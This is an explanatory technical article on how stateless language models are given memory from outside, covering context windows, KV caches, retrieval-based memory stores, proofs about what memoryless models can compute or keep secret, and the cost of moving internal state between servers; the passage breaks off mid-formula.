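# Stateless AI instances with externally supplied memory

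## How a model without memory is given one

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and generates a continuation. It keeps nothing between requests, though it can appear to remember in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, where most people encounter one. When a user mentions a sister on Monday and asks about her on Friday, an ordinary program outside the model has kept a record of Monday and supplies it to the model. OpenAI describes each text request to its models as "independent and stateless", and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer who builds a conversation with Claude sends the full history with every new message. Any copy of the model can therefore continue a conversation that another copy began, and a copy can just as easily be given someone else's history.

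### What happens in one call

Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour and are identical in every copy. An *instance* is a running copy that handles a request or session. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The tokens it receives for one call are its *context*, and the *context window* is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that a call can hold.

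Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break a call into steps. The model turns each token of the context into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. It multiplies the list at the last position by a learned matrix that has one row for every token in its vocabulary, which yields a score for each possible next token (there are usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them). The scores become probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token, often by drawing from those probabilities with a pseudo-random number generator. The chosen token joins the context and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Slightly simplified, their formula for the whole call is

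$$Y = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid c),\, R\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the context, $P_\theta$ for the probabilities, $D_\lambda$ for the decoder with its settings, $R$ for the state of the random number generator and $Y$ for the output. Fix all of these, along with the details of the arithmetic on the chip, and only one output is possible.

The formula has no term for earlier calls. A call uses $\theta$ without changing it, $R$ holds only random numbers, and the context $c$ arrives with the request and lasts only until the request ends. The model is therefore *stateless*, which means that once the server has returned $Y$, the exchange affects the next call only if someone copies it into the next $c$.

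A model does retain some information within a call. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a call into *prefill*, in which the model processes the context, and *decode*, in which it generates tokens one at a time. The model saves intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the context for every new token. In most models these are key and value vectors, one set per token and attention layer, known collectively as the *KV cache*, which grows with every token. Some recent models replace part of the cache with a *recurrent state*, a summary of all earlier tokens that stays the same size however long the text gets. The KV cache and the recurrent state together make up the model's *internal state*. A server can delete all of it and rebuild it from the tokens by running prefill again.

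### One conversation on two machines

Suppose a provider runs the same model on two machines, A and B. A user, Maya, tells a chat app that her daughter is allergic to eggs and needs a birthday cake. The app sends her message to the provider as context $c_1$, and a scheduler happens to choose machine A. Machine A prefills $c_1$, decodes a reply $y_1$ recommending a chocolate cake raised with vinegar and baking soda, and returns the text. The app saves both messages.

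Ten minutes later Maya writes: "How long does it need?" On its own the question has no answer. Machine A is busy by now, so the scheduler chooses B, which has never processed a word of Maya's. But the app sends B more than the question. It sends

$$c_2 = c_1 + y_1 + u_2$$

where $u_2$ is the new message and the plus signs mean joining the texts end to end. Machine B prefills the whole of $c_2$, including the recipe that A generated, so the cake is there for "it" to refer to. B replies that the cake needs about 35 minutes in the oven. Had the app sent only $u_2$, B could not have answered, and neither could A.

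The next request to reach B comes from Oskar, who has a leaking bath. An hour ago, another machine told him to reseal the edge with silicone, and now he also asks, "How long does it need?" B prefills Oskar's transcript and replies that silicone should cure for about 24 hours. The weights and the final question are the same as they were a minute earlier. B can continue Oskar's conversation only because his transcript now comes before the question.

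The transcript also does not have to be true. Anthropic says earlier replies "don't necessarily need to actually originate from Claude", and developers may insert synthetic ones. If Maya's app had swapped the chocolate cake for a lemon tart before sending $c_2$, B would have given the baking time of a lemon tart, because it has no record of its own to check the transcript against.

Providers do have a reason to send the second turn to machine A, which may still hold the KV cache from the first. *Routing and Cache Retention for Multi-Turn LLM Inference* (Miao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a warm route. A cold route sends the turn to another machine, which has to recompute the prefix, but it can still be better if the first machine is overloaded. In the paper's mathematical model of such a cluster, evicting a cache increases the computation needed for the next turn but does not change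 the user's behaviour.

B may not compute exactly what A would have computed, because chips round after each arithmetic step. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which researchers sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times, with the decoder always taking the most probable token. They got 80 different completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 completions were identical.

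Reusing a cache can have the same effect. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the next-token scores a model computes from a reused cache with those it computes from scratch. With the default settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program, a Llama model's scores were bit-for-bit equal in 3 of 14 comparisons. They built their own serving engine, with a machine-checked proof that every cached entry equals the recomputed one, and its scores matched in all 14. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces the cause to how a single request is processed. In its experiments, outputs repeated token for token with no other traffic and no cache, but reusing a prefix changes how many tokens the machine computes in one pass. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a different number or version of graphics chips can also alter responses,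 so A and B need the same hardware too.

In a long chain of reasoning, an early difference of this kind can lead to a different final answer. But these differences carry no information about who asked what. They also occur within machine A itself, between a busy afternoon and night.

### Text, internal state and learned add-ons

Maya's past reached B as text, the most common form. The text can be a full transcript, a page of notes or a few records that a search program has found. Anyone with access to the file can read and correct it, and any language model can use it, including a competitor's. One exception is the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's interface returns in encrypted form by default, so a developer can save it and send it back but cannot read it. Text takes up room in the context window, however, and the model has to prefill it again in each call that lacks a warm cache.

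A provider can instead supply the internal state directly and skip the prefill. This works only if the receiving model can use that state, which usually requires the same weights. Another model may have a different number of layers, and even if the dimensions match, its training will have given the numbers in the state different meanings.

People cannot read internal state the way they read a note, but this protects its contents less than it might seem. Each entry in a KV cache belongs to a particular token, and someone who holds the cache can recover the prompt from it. A recurrent state mixes many tokens into each number, so no token has its own entry to inspect or delete. Fu and colleagues showed that it still carries usable history. They prepared pairs of conversations with the same public text but different private rules, then moved the recurrent state from one conversation into the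 other before the final question, leaving the KV cache in place. The model's preference between the two possible answers changed.

Training can also store a past in a compact set of numbers. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a short artificial KV cache. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a model first generates questions and answers about each chunk of a document collection. A training program then adjusts the cache until the model predicts nearly the same answers with the cache loaded as it does with the chunk in its context. The model's weights stay frozen, and the resulting cache takes 10 to 100 times less space than the original tokens.

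Other researchers put the document into a small add-on to the weights, known as a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The usual way to make one is context distillation, which trains the adapted weights $\theta_c$ to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

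Here KL measures how far two probability distributions differ, $x$ is a question and $y$ an answer. The adapted model should answer without the document $c$ as the original would with $c$ in its context. That training is slow. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to produce the adapter directly, in under a second per document. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, a small Gemma model with such an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the passage in its context. For a document of 128,000 tokens, putting it in the context needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, and the adapter less than 50 megabytes.

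*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a model with 284 billion weights, twenty times larger than any earlier target. In their test, the model predicted each next token of an unseen document, given the true tokens before it. It got 84.9% right with the adapter and 63.4% without. About one token in seven was still wrong with the adapter, which makes it unreliable for recalling a telephone number, though it may be good enough for the gist of a manual. An adapter works only with the model it was made for. The network that makes adapters can be moved to another model if it is given new entry and exit layers, which make up about a tenth of its size or less.

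The document stored in an adapter or a trained cache can't be read directly, so the practical way to inspect one is to load it and ask the model questions. Both still count as memory supplied from outside, because the operator can unload them and get the original model back. Text and weights can also be combined. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) updates its weights in response to a supervisor's written comments. The adapters for this can be stored as ordinary language, and a network converts them into numbers only when the agent needs them.

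### How a memory store works

Sending a month of Maya's conversations with every request is impractical. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: long histories overflow any context window, the computation needed for prefill grows with the square of their length, and models often miss facts in the middle of a long context. Developers therefore keep the conversations in a *memory store*, which is a file, database or index outside the model, and retrieve only what the current request needs.

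The *harness* is the program that does the fetching. It assembles the context, calls the model and carries out the model's requests to use tools. Many harnesses also keep a *session log*, an append-only record of everything that happened in a session. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares such external memory to a shopping list, which doesn't change the shopper's own memory but lets them recognize what they need instead of having to recall it.

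Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a cycle of writing, managing and reading with two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\, g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, the model $\pi_\theta$ receives an input $x_t$, its current goals $g_t$ and whatever the reading procedure $\mathcal{R}$ retrieves from the store $M_t$, and it produces an action $a_t$. The procedure $\mathcal{U}$ then updates the store using the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward $r_t$. This update changes only the store and leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed.

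In Maya's case, a model acting as the *writer* might reduce her first conversation to the note "daughter is allergic to eggs". Managing the store means merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting outdated notes. If Maya later reports that the allergy has passed, the system must delete the old note. Mem0, one of the ten systems that Omri and colleagues examined, checks every new fact against the existing ones to determine whether to add, update or delete an entry. Many other systems do little or no upkeep, so their stores keep growing.

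Reading usually relies on *embeddings*. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Retrieval then goes as follows:

1. The harness cuts the stored material into chunks, which can be single notes or long passages.
2. The embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, and the harness saves the vector in an index next to the text.
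3. When a new message arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too.
4. The index compares this vector with the stored ones and returns the closest few.
5. The harness pastes the text of those chunks into the context, and the main model, now the *reader*, generates its reply.

This example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Maya asks what she could bake for a school party, and the embedding model turns her question into (0.8, 0.6). The note about eggs has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and a note about her car insurance has (−0.6, 0.8). A common measure of closeness multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. This gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the eggs and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the insurance, so only the egg note goes into the context. The model that answers Maya never receives the vectors, so a developer can replace it without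 changing the index. Changing the embedding model means embedding everything again.

The text most similar to a question may not be the most useful. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs an error log from two sessions ago, which may share little wording with the question. Some systems therefore have a model rewrite the question before the search. Getting this right seems worth the effort. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, replacing an active memory system with one long context cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%.

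Summarising can also lose information. When a session is about to overflow the context window, the harness can replace the long context with a shorter version so that work can continue, which is called *compaction*. In Du's illustration, an early instruction never to call the production database directly survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. The same loss can occur in a *handoff*, when one instance passes its state to another that continues the work. False information survives as well as true information, and an attacker who adds some to the store can influence later sessions, which is called *memory poisoning*.

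The simplest systems use fixed rules to decide what to keep, while in others the model decides by calling tools. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to take notes and then delete the original passages from their own context. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long research questions, these models reached up to 52% accuracy, while ordinary ones stayed around 5%. Liu and colleagues call them stateful language models, which is a little confusing because the notes are stored outside the model, as in other memory systems, and a call without them starts from nothing.

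### Changing the weights instead

A developer could also teach a model about Maya by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples. The knowledge would then take up no room in the context and need no search. But every instance that loads the new weights would have it, whoever the user was, unless the provider kept a separate version for each person. Removing a fact would also be harder than deleting a note about eggs, because the fact is spread over billions of weights. Fine-tuning also needs a suitable set of examples, risks overfitting when there are few of them, and has to be repeated when a preference changes, as Charakorn and colleagues point out.

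The main commercial interfaces of 2026 supply memory through the context instead. OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers, so that the developer sends only an identifier, but the earlier conversation still goes back into the context, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as input. The company also states that it does not train on data sent through this interface without explicit consent. Anthropic has a similar storage option in beta, with threads that expire five minutes after their last request. Neither company's guide to conversations describes weights that change from one call to the next. Methods that change weights for each document or task appear in the research of 2026, although Interval, the company behind Internalizer, intends to apply its method commercially.

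The idea of separating a fixed processor from a changeable record is much older than language models. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine with a finite control, which has a limited number of states, and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. Anything that does not fit in the control has to go on the tape. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, treats each request on its own, and browsers send back small files called cookies so that a site can recognise a returning visitor. Developers still compare language models to HTTP, as in *Stateless Gemini API and Maintaining Continuous Conversations for Multiple Users*, a thread on Google's forum about keeping five users' chats separate. From 2014, Memory Networks and Neural Turing Machines gave neural networks an external memory that they learned to read and write during training. In 2023, MemGPT borrowed an approach from operating systems.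 It treats the context window as a computer's small main memory and a set of searchable databases as its disk, and the model itself issues the commands that move text between them.

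## What can be proved about a memoryless model with an external store

If two pasts produce the same context, a stateless model gives any particular reply with the same probability after either one. If the two pasts require different replies, the model can't be reliably right about both. Proofs about the limits of memoryless models mostly work by finding such a pair of pasts. An external store helps by making their contexts differ.

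### Computing power

Suppose a model reads a row of opening brackets and then a row of closing brackets, one piece at a time, and has to report whether the two rows are equally long. Between pieces it can keep only what fits in its context window. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $N$ tokens, there are about $V^N$ possible contexts. Since that number is finite, if the rows can be any length, two different counts of opening brackets must leave the model with the same context. The model then can't tell the two counts apart, even though a closing row that matches one doesn't match the other.

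*Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. The limit is remote, because with a vocabulary of $V = 100{,}000$ tokens and a window of $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ tokens, the number of ways to fill the window, $V^N$, has about five million digits.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the limit by attaching a read-write store to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, without changing the model's weights. The combination simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. This machine, $U_{15,2}$, has 15 states and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under its head in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and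 the next state.

The store is a dictionary that maps names to values. It holds each tape cell under its number, the position of the head, one prompt for each state, and the prompt to run next. Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is at cell 42, which contains a 0. One step goes like this:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for state A and inserts the 0 from cell 42.
2. After some worked examples, the prompt amounts to: "The result is *write 0, move right, go to B*. If 0 = 1, the result is *write 1, move right, go to A*."
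3. Since 0 does not equal 1, the model outputs the first result.
4. The harness writes 0 in cell 42, changes the head position to 43 and loads the prompt for state B.

The loop repeats until the next instruction is "halt". Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, so the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, with the decoder always taking the most probable token, and every output was correct, so a run of any length is also correct. The harness does only simple pattern matching and counting, which a finite automaton could also do, so the result doesn't depend on computing power in the harness.

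The store contributes the unlimited tape, and the model contributes lookups in a 29-row table, which a printed card could also provide. The theorem therefore removes a limit on what the combined system can compute in principle, but it is weak evidence about the model. It does not imply that the model could write the program it is running, or run it reliably. Schuurmans describes the behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not handle if-then-else instructions dependably, which is why the prompts use only "if". Even a model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time would finish 10,000 steps without a mistake in only 37% of runs. Speed is another problem. In the general construction of *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of steps in the simulated computation, so a million-step program needs on the order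 of a million calls.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) themselves object that the pattern matching in the earlier result still does some of the computing, and their second construction has no parser. The model reads the front of a long string through its window and appends its output to the end, and the window then moves forward one symbol. The unread part of the string serves as the memory. With a single system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules that a universal machine of this kind needs.

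This construction depends on how many symbols the model appends each time the window advances by one. If the model always appends exactly one, the unread part of the string never grows. *Position* (2026) proves that such a system has only the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. Schuurmans and colleagues let the model append two symbols in certain cases, so the string can grow without limit. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves more generally that a model of fixed size with a window of length $s(n)$, for inputs of length $n$, can solve the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to $s(n)$. In these results, the model's size is fixed, and the amount of memory available to it determines which problems it can solve.

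### Keeping a secret

The host in a game of Hangman has to pick a word and stick to it. Suppose the host is a chat model whose provider discards its hidden reasoning after each turn, so the next call receives only the visible transcript. The model has replied that it has a word in mind and displayed six blanks. Both GALAXY and JUNGLE fit this transcript. The player then asks whether there is an A. The host must fill in the second and fourth blanks if the word is GALAXY and answer no if it is JUNGLE, but the context is identical in both cases.

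Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this into a theorem. A model restricted to the public transcript $H_{t-1}$ and the player's new message $x_t$ draws its reply from

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

while the rules of the game determine a correct reply $\mathcal{R}(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$ for each secret $s$. As long as two secrets fit the transcript and require different replies, $\pi$ would have to give each of those replies a probability of 1. The model could avoid this by writing its word in the chat, but then there would be no secret left to guess. GALAXY and JUNGLE come from a real game. Gemini 3's interface displays summaries of its reasoning, and in a test in November 2025 the summary named GALAXY on the first turn and JUNGLE on the second. Gemini told the player that there was no A.

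The theorem is easy to overstate, in two ways. It needs the secret to be a free choice, one that could have turned out differently with the same weights and transcript. A model that always plays PLANET passes the definition of consistency without remembering anything, because every call produces the same word again. (A player will notice in the second game.)

The theorem still allows a host without a secret to answer consistently. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) illustrates this with Bulls-and-Cows, in which the host picks a number with five different digits and scores each guess by how many digits are in the right place and how many are misplaced. Each turn, a host with no number can draw one at random from those that fit all its earlier answers and score the guess against it, so its answers never conflict. In the simulations, games against this host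 took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against an honest host, so a player could not tell the two apart by the results. A malicious host that always gave the answer leaving the most numbers possible raised the average to 8.37 guesses.

Playing this way means checking every earlier answer on every turn, and mistakes are permanent. A simulated host that did it correctly on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026, and it contradicted itself by the seventh turn in all of them. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed it, ChatGPT scored it as two digits right. Five games is a small sample, but the transcripts are public.

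Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used another test for a hidden choice in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, inserted a reply confirming that it had done so, and asked whether it had chosen a particular number. They asked about each number in a fresh conversation. If the model had settled on a number, the probabilities of "yes" for the ten numbers would have to add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models they added up to less than 0.05, so these models almost always answered "no". A total near 1 doesn't demonstrate a hidden number either. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers but 0.08 with twenty.

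Their version of twenty questions is harder to interpret. GPT-4o got through 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of games, and in only 21% when it was given the object at every step. Many of the contradictions therefore probably came from errors in comparing objects.

Baldelli and colleagues designed a test that separates these possibilities better. An ordinary program plays four turns against the model and then copies the conversation into several branches. In one branch, it asks the model to reveal the secret. In each of the others, it asks whether a particular candidate is the secret. The five candidates are the revealed secret and four alternatives that fit the transcript equally well. The model passes if it confirms the secret it revealed and rejects the alternatives. The researchers used Hangman and a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition,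 and ran each combination 50 times.

The comparison covered a plain model, four existing memory systems, and several designs that keep private information. The simplest private design puts all earlier reasoning back into the context. The others give the model a short page of private notes. Either the model updates the notes when it chooses to, or a separate call rewrites them after every turn. The table gives the percentage of runs passed, first for Hangman and then for the medical exercise. For the designs with private notes, it shows the versions that replace the whole page at each update.

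| What the model receives besides the transcript | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Mem0 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 50 | 4 / 20 | 8 / 18 |
| A-Mem | 6 / 4 | 6 / 32 | 2 / 12 | 2 / 28 |
| LightMem | 0 / 0 | 6 / 38 | 6 / 10 | 8 / 10 |
| MemoryOS | 0 / 0 | 14 / 2 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 6 |
| All earlier reasoning | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
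| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

In Hangman, the four memory systems did no better than the plain model because their stores, though outside the transcript, held the wrong information. Mem0 extracts facts from the visible conversation, where the secret word never appeared, so it stored notes such as the player's wish to guess the letter "h". When a separate call rewrites the notes, that call also receives the model's private reasoning from the turn, so it can record "Secret word: planet" before the provider discards the reasoning. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning.

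The medical results are less clear. Baldelli and colleagues write that the memory systems again performed no better than plain models, but GPT-OSS 120B passed 50% of runs with Mem0 and 26% without. This is likely because the model often chose sarcoidosis when asked for a random condition, and a model that arrives at sarcoidosis in every branch passes without having stored anything. Qwen3 32B passed 20% of runs or fewer with every design, and it often revealed the condition in its visible replies. A private store makes it possible to keep a secret, but the model still has to use the store and keep its contents out of visible replies.

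Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server hold the secret number instead of the model. The server draws the number, stores it in a database and scores the guesses with ordinary code. Before the first guess, it also publishes a hash, a fingerprint computed from the number and some random padding. When the game ends, the player can recompute the hash to confirm that the number never changed.

The theorem applies to a model that receives only the public transcript, and providers can change what a model receives. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default, and OpenAI lets developers send it back. A model that receives its earlier reasoning could retain the word GALAXY, if the word appeared in that reasoning.

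### Information that a store has lost

In Hangman the secret never reached the store. A store can also hold a fact and later lose it, and much the same proof applies. *MIGRO* (2026), which presents a memory system that keeps exact records for successive models to use, gives the example of a project budget. The user first sets it at 17, then revises it to 18 and finally to 19. A store that overwrites old values then contains only 19, and it would contain the same thing if the first budget had been 16. If someone asks what the budget was in version 1, the right answer is 17 in one history and 16 in the other, but the reader gets the same question and the same store in both.

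To state this in general, let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of questions that anyone might ask later, and let $\mathrm{Ans}(q, R)$ be the correct answer to question $q$ given the history $R$. Two histories are equivalent if no question in the set separates them:

$$R \sim_{\mathcal{Q}} R' \iff \mathrm{Ans}(q, R) = \mathrm{Ans}(q, R') \ \text{for all } q \in \mathcal{Q}$$

Let $F(R)$ be what the store contains after history $R$. *MIGRO*'s proposition is that if $F(R_1) = F(R_2)$ but some question in $\mathcal{Q}$ has different right answers for $R_1$ and $R_2$, then no reader that has only the question and the store can guarantee the right answer for both. Guessing doesn't help, because if the right answer for $R_1$ is 17, a reader that answers 17 with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ for $R_1$ and at most $1 - p$ for $R_2$. This holds however capable the reader is, so upgrading the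 model will not recover the lost information.

The proposition leads to a definition of a good enough memory. A stored state is *sufficient* for a set of questions if it separates every pair of histories that those questions could separate:

$$F(R_1) = F(R_2) \implies R_1 \sim_{\mathcal{Q}} R_2$$

Whether a state is sufficient depends on the questions people will ask. If they will only ask for the latest budget, 19 is sufficient and the store can discard the rest, but if they may ask about any version, the store must keep all three numbers. A summary that was adequate for last year's questions can therefore fail on this year's.

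*Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to measure how much a store must hold. It groups histories that require the same answers to everything that could come next. With $N$ groups, a sufficient state needs $\log_2 N$ bits, rounded up to a whole number. In the paper's example, an agent has explored a program with a time-zone bug and must now name the file to edit and decide whether the function should return a time with or without a time zone. Six possible explorations lead to only four different pairs of answers, so two bits are enough, however long the explorations were. In the budget example, if each version could be any of 1,024 amounts, storing the latest takes 10 bits and storing all three takes 30.

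The storage needed grows with the history if any detail might matter later. A history of $n$ independent yes-or-no facts needs $n$ bits if a later question can be about any one of them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) concludes that no fixed-size summary is enough to answer all such questions about histories of unlimited length. An agent that compacts its context by repeatedly replacing it with a two-page summary must therefore eventually lose a detail needed to answer some possible question, no matter how well the model summarizes.

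All of this assumes that the reader has no other information, that the store's contents don't depend on the question, and that the answers must always be right. Dropping any of these assumptions changes the result. A harness that also keeps the full session log can find the 17 there, and a reader with the information that budgets usually rise by one each time might guess it. The proof also doesn't apply when a search fails to find a record, because the record is still in the store and a better search could return it. Overwriting, however, removes the record. A system that deletes the note about Maya's daughter's egg allergy once the allergy has passed can no longer report that she had it, though the user may want it forgotten.

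### What the proofs leave to measurement

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the theory on tasks where they knew exactly what information each step needed. In one task, four models alternately stored and recalled values, with room for only half of the values that might come up. When the needed value was missing, the models' average accuracy was 11.3%. Restoring the value raised accuracy to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered it to zero. This shows that the missing information caused the errors, as the proofs predict.

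But a large enough store did not ensure accuracy. In another task, each step added together two of the previous 16 results, and the store had room for all 16. Under a common rule that discards the item unused for longest, the store lost results that were still needed, and accuracy was 41%. Keeping exactly the last 16 results gave 93.4%. The model made the remaining errors even though the store held every result it needed.

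The requirement is hard to calculate for real work because nobody can list all the possible histories and all the questions that might follow. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening memory, calls estimating it an open problem. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated it for 3,592 runs of OpenHands, a coding agent. Runs that had to carry more information failed more often, but the association was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for run length and task difficulty. The limit on information is real, but it may not be the usual reason coding agents fail.

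A sufficient state is also useful only if the reader can find the right record and interpret it. *MIGRO* guarantees exact recovery of the records it saves, but it leaves to experiments the question of whether a different model can answer well from them.

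## Measurements of moving internal state between identical servers

Two copies of the same model can use each other's internal state without translation. The remaining questions are whether sending the state is faster than rebuilding it from the text, and whether the second machine then continues exactly as the first would have.

### Why operators move state

During prefill the model processes many tokens at once, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. During decode the chip has to fetch the weights and the KV cache from memory for every new token, so much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. *RAPID-Serve* (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026) demonstrated this by restricting calculations to some of an AMD chip's compute units. Prefill-sized multiplications slowed down with fewer units, while decode-sized ones ran about as fast on half of them. *BanaServe* (He, Xu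 and colleagues, 2025) found that prefill machines running a 13-billion-weight Llama model used about 95% of their compute and 35% of their memory, while decode machines used about 35% of their compute and much more of their memory than prefill machines did.

When one machine handles both prefill and decode, a long document from one user can delay replies to everyone else. Large operators therefore often run the two stages on separate groups of machines, which engineers call disaggregated serving. Every request then has to change machines at least once.

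Load balancing is another reason to move a cache between machines. A scheduler that always sends users back to the machine holding their cache can overload it, and He and colleagues point out that a machine with many cached prefixes attracts more requests and so caches even more. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) cites production data from Alibaba in which the least busy decode machine in a group changed in 42% of consecutive five-minute windows.

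An operator who plans a shutdown can send the caches elsewhere first, but a crash destroys whatever was in the chip's memory. If no other machine has a copy, the replacement machine has to prefill the text again.

### One request, built on A and used on B

Suppose Maya pastes a 4,096-token school allergy policy into her chat app and asks a question about it. Machine A does the prefill and machine B the decode. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *fabric-lib*, describe the software that Perplexity, an AI search company, uses in production for this kind of transfer. In outline, it works like this:

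1. B reserves pages of memory on its graphics chip and gives A their addresses, along with keys that allow A to write there.
2. A starts the prefill. As soon as one layer has produced its key and value vectors, A's network card starts writing them into B's memory, while A's chip computes the next layer.
3. The pieces can arrive in any order, so B's software counts them.
4. When the count is complete, B has the whole cache and can start to decode. In vLLM, B computes the first token again itself.
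5. A frees its copy and takes the next prompt.

The software reached 400 Gbit/s on both Nvidia's and Amazon's network hardware. Sending layer by layer lets most of the transfer happen during the prefill, so the user waits only for whatever is left when the prefill ends.

If the model also has a recurrent state, A has to send that too. Another request that shares only the first half of Maya's prompt can reuse the first half of her KV cache, but it can reuse a recurrent state only if a machine saved one at exactly that point in the prompt. *Prefill-as-a-Service*, a 2026 design from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, therefore treats the two separately.

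### How much there is to send

The size of a KV cache in bytes is

$$S_{\mathrm{KV}} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times n$$

where $L$ is the number of attention layers, $H$ the number of KV heads in each layer (sets of key and value vectors), $d$ the width of a head, $b$ the number of bytes per number and $n$ the number of tokens. The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value.

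Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, has 32 layers, but only 8 of them use a KV cache. Villani (2026), in *LatentPort*, gives its dimensions: 4 KV heads of width 256, with 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore takes

$$2 \times 8 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 32{,}768 \text{ bytes} = 32 \text{ KiB}$$

and Maya's 4,096 tokens take 128 MiB. The other 24 layers each keep a recurrent state of 32 × 128 × 128 numbers at 4 bytes each, which comes to 48 MiB in total whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A small buffer of recent inputs adds another 1.5 MiB. The total is 186,122,240 bytes, the same figure that Villani reports for the complete state.

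Models in which every layer uses a KV cache need much more. Qwen3-32B has 64 such layers and takes 256 KiB per token, or 1 GiB for Maya's prompt. Llama-3.1-70B takes 320 KiB per token, so the cache for a 64,000-token context takes about 21 GB.

### Sending the state or recomputing it

Over a 10 Gbit/s link, the state of Qwen3.5-9B takes

$$\frac{186{,}122{,}240 \times 8}{10^{10}} \approx 0.15 \text{ seconds}$$

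The text is about 11,000 times smaller than the state. At 4 bytes per token it is 16 KiB, and it crosses the same link in about 13 millionths of a second, but B then has to run the prefill. *KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) reports a prefill time of 0.085 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, on an RTX 5090 graphics card. At that rate, 4,096 tokens would take roughly 0.35 seconds, so sending the state would be more than twice as fast.

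In general, sending is faster when

$$\frac{8S(n)}{R} + t_o < T(n)$$

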